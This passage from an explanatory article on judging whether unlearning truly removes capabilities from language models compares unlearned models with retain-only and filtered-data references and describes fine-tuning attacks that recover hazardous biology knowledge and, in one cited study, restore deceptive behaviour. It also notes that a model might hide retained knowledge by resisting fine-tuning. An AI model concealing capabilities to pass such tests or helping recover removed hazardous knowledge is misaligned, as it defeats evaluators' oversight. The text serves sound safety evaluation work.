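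Chen and colleagues' method, Forget-Retain Pruning, zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data. The version in the table came closest to the retain-only model, but it scored 0.499 for general usefulness, compared with 0.658 for the retain-only model.

A model whose general behaviour has been damaged can appear to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 27 points for the version unlearned with RMU and by 30 for one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

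The amount of fine-tuning can also reverse the conclusion about whether a capability was removed. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one unlearned model was fine-tuned on examples of deception. After ten examples, 2.2 and 3.3 per cent of its answers were flagged in two runs. After 25 examples, 88.3 per cent were flagged. Evaluators should therefore report the whole learning curve.

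How well a model performs before retraining matters too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a model unlearned with RMU was at first much worse at predicting medical text than models that had never trained on such text. Yet it needed only one-thirteenth as many training tokens to catch up with an ordinary model as did a model whose developers had removed medical words from its training data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) accounts for unequal starts by comparing versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack and scoring them on held-out facts.

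The verdict can also differ between datasets. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget one class of picture, then fine-tuned them and a retrained model in the same way. The unlearned generators regained less of the forgotten class than the retrained one did on handwritten digits, but every unlearned generator regained more on faces.

### Why slow relearning is not enough

Developers can make relearning slower without removing anything. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found how large this extra resistance can be. They trained models on text without medical documents, and after every 50 training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had left out. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the results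 were:

| Training | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Medical documents filtered out | 0.10 million |
| The same, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Medical tokens filtered out | 0.23 million |
| Medical documents filtered out, with suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning text as the filtered one, although neither had learned medicine from the filtered documents. Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore different from lack of knowledge. A model that kept its knowledge but resisted fine-tuning strongly enough could pass a test of relearning speed.

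A determined attacker may still get past such resistance. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A fair comparison requires searching for the settings at which each model learns fastest, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

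### Matching outputs and distillation

A model can give the same answers as a retain-only model and still fail the criterion. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and a retain-only model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the retain-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the same probabilities.

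Next they fine-tuned all three on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the retain-only model and the model that had started from random weights, which relearned it at about the same rate. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic experiment where the forgotten skills were multiplication and division. Ordinary testing would have found almost no difference between the models in either experiment.

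Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and the result suggests a way to remove a capability. Developers can apply ordinary unlearning first and then distil the unlearned model into a new one, which copies the behaviour but doesn't inherit the old weights. This still requires training a model from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights:

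New starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α determines how much of the old model is kept, and β scales the noise. The damaged model is then trained to copy the unlearned one. Robustness was measured on a scale where 0 is ordinary unlearning and 1 is retraining on filtered data. Larger values of α made the model more robust, but repairing the damage took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

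The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn the WMDP subjects, but the model lost nearly 5 per cent on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

### Filtered models as a reference

For hazardous knowledge, the nearest thing to a retain-only model is one trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture on 550 billion tokens, and released them. Researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one.

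The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Ideally, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning a retrained model on harmless data should not bring back the forgotten content. The filtered models met this standard, as training on Wikipedia articles left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

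A model trained on filtered data is only an approximate reference, because filters miss some relevant documents and discard some harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, and their stronger filter removed over 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The effect also depends on whether the filter removes tokens or whole documents. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing individual medical tokens set back medical learning as much as cutting the training computation about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. An unlearned model could therefore pass against one reference and fail against the other, so evaluators need to report how they filtered the reference model's data.

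### Objections to the criterion

It is easier to show that a model fails this criterion than that it meets it, because nobody can try every prompt, steering vector or fine-tuning run. If the treated model reliably beats the retain-only model in even one setting, some of the capability remains. A pass covers only the settings that the evaluator tried, and it is stronger evidence if they include attacks known to work on similar models. For RMU, training on one mixture of data recovered far more than training on either part alone, which is a reason to distrust a pass based on a single attack.

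The cost of training a reference model is a more practical difficulty. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation in O'Brien's experiments, but developers still have to train the model. Those who can't afford to can test the unlearning method on models that already have a filtered counterpart, although the results may not apply to their own model. They can also use Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, which work for separate pieces of knowledge but not for a skill such as programming, where practice on some tasks helps with others. The Unlearning Depth Score can still rank unlearned models against one another without a reference.

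One might also object that removal is the wrong goal. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach, although they doubt that anyone can measure this reliably. Removal also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that meets the criterion can still help someone who supplies the missing knowledge. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

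### How to report a result

An evaluator who wants to claim removal could proceed as follows:

1. State who will have access to the model, and whether they can only prompt it or can also alter its activations or weights.
2. Report the score before and after the intervention in ordinary use, together with scores for abilities that should have survived.
3. List the settings tried. For each one, say what was held fixed and at what value, and leave everything else free to respond.
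4. Give the same settings to a retain-only model or the best available substitute. Report both scores and explain how the reference was built.
5. If outsiders will have the weights, fine-tune both models on the same data, choosing the most effective learning rate for each. Report the whole curve, scored on facts that the training data do not contain.
6. Limit the claim to the kinds of access and the amount of effort tested.

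For the model with the gate, the report might read: "In ordinary use, the score fell from 80 to 25 per cent. With the gate held open, it was 80, compared with 25 for a retain-only model. The edit suppressed the capability but did not remove it."
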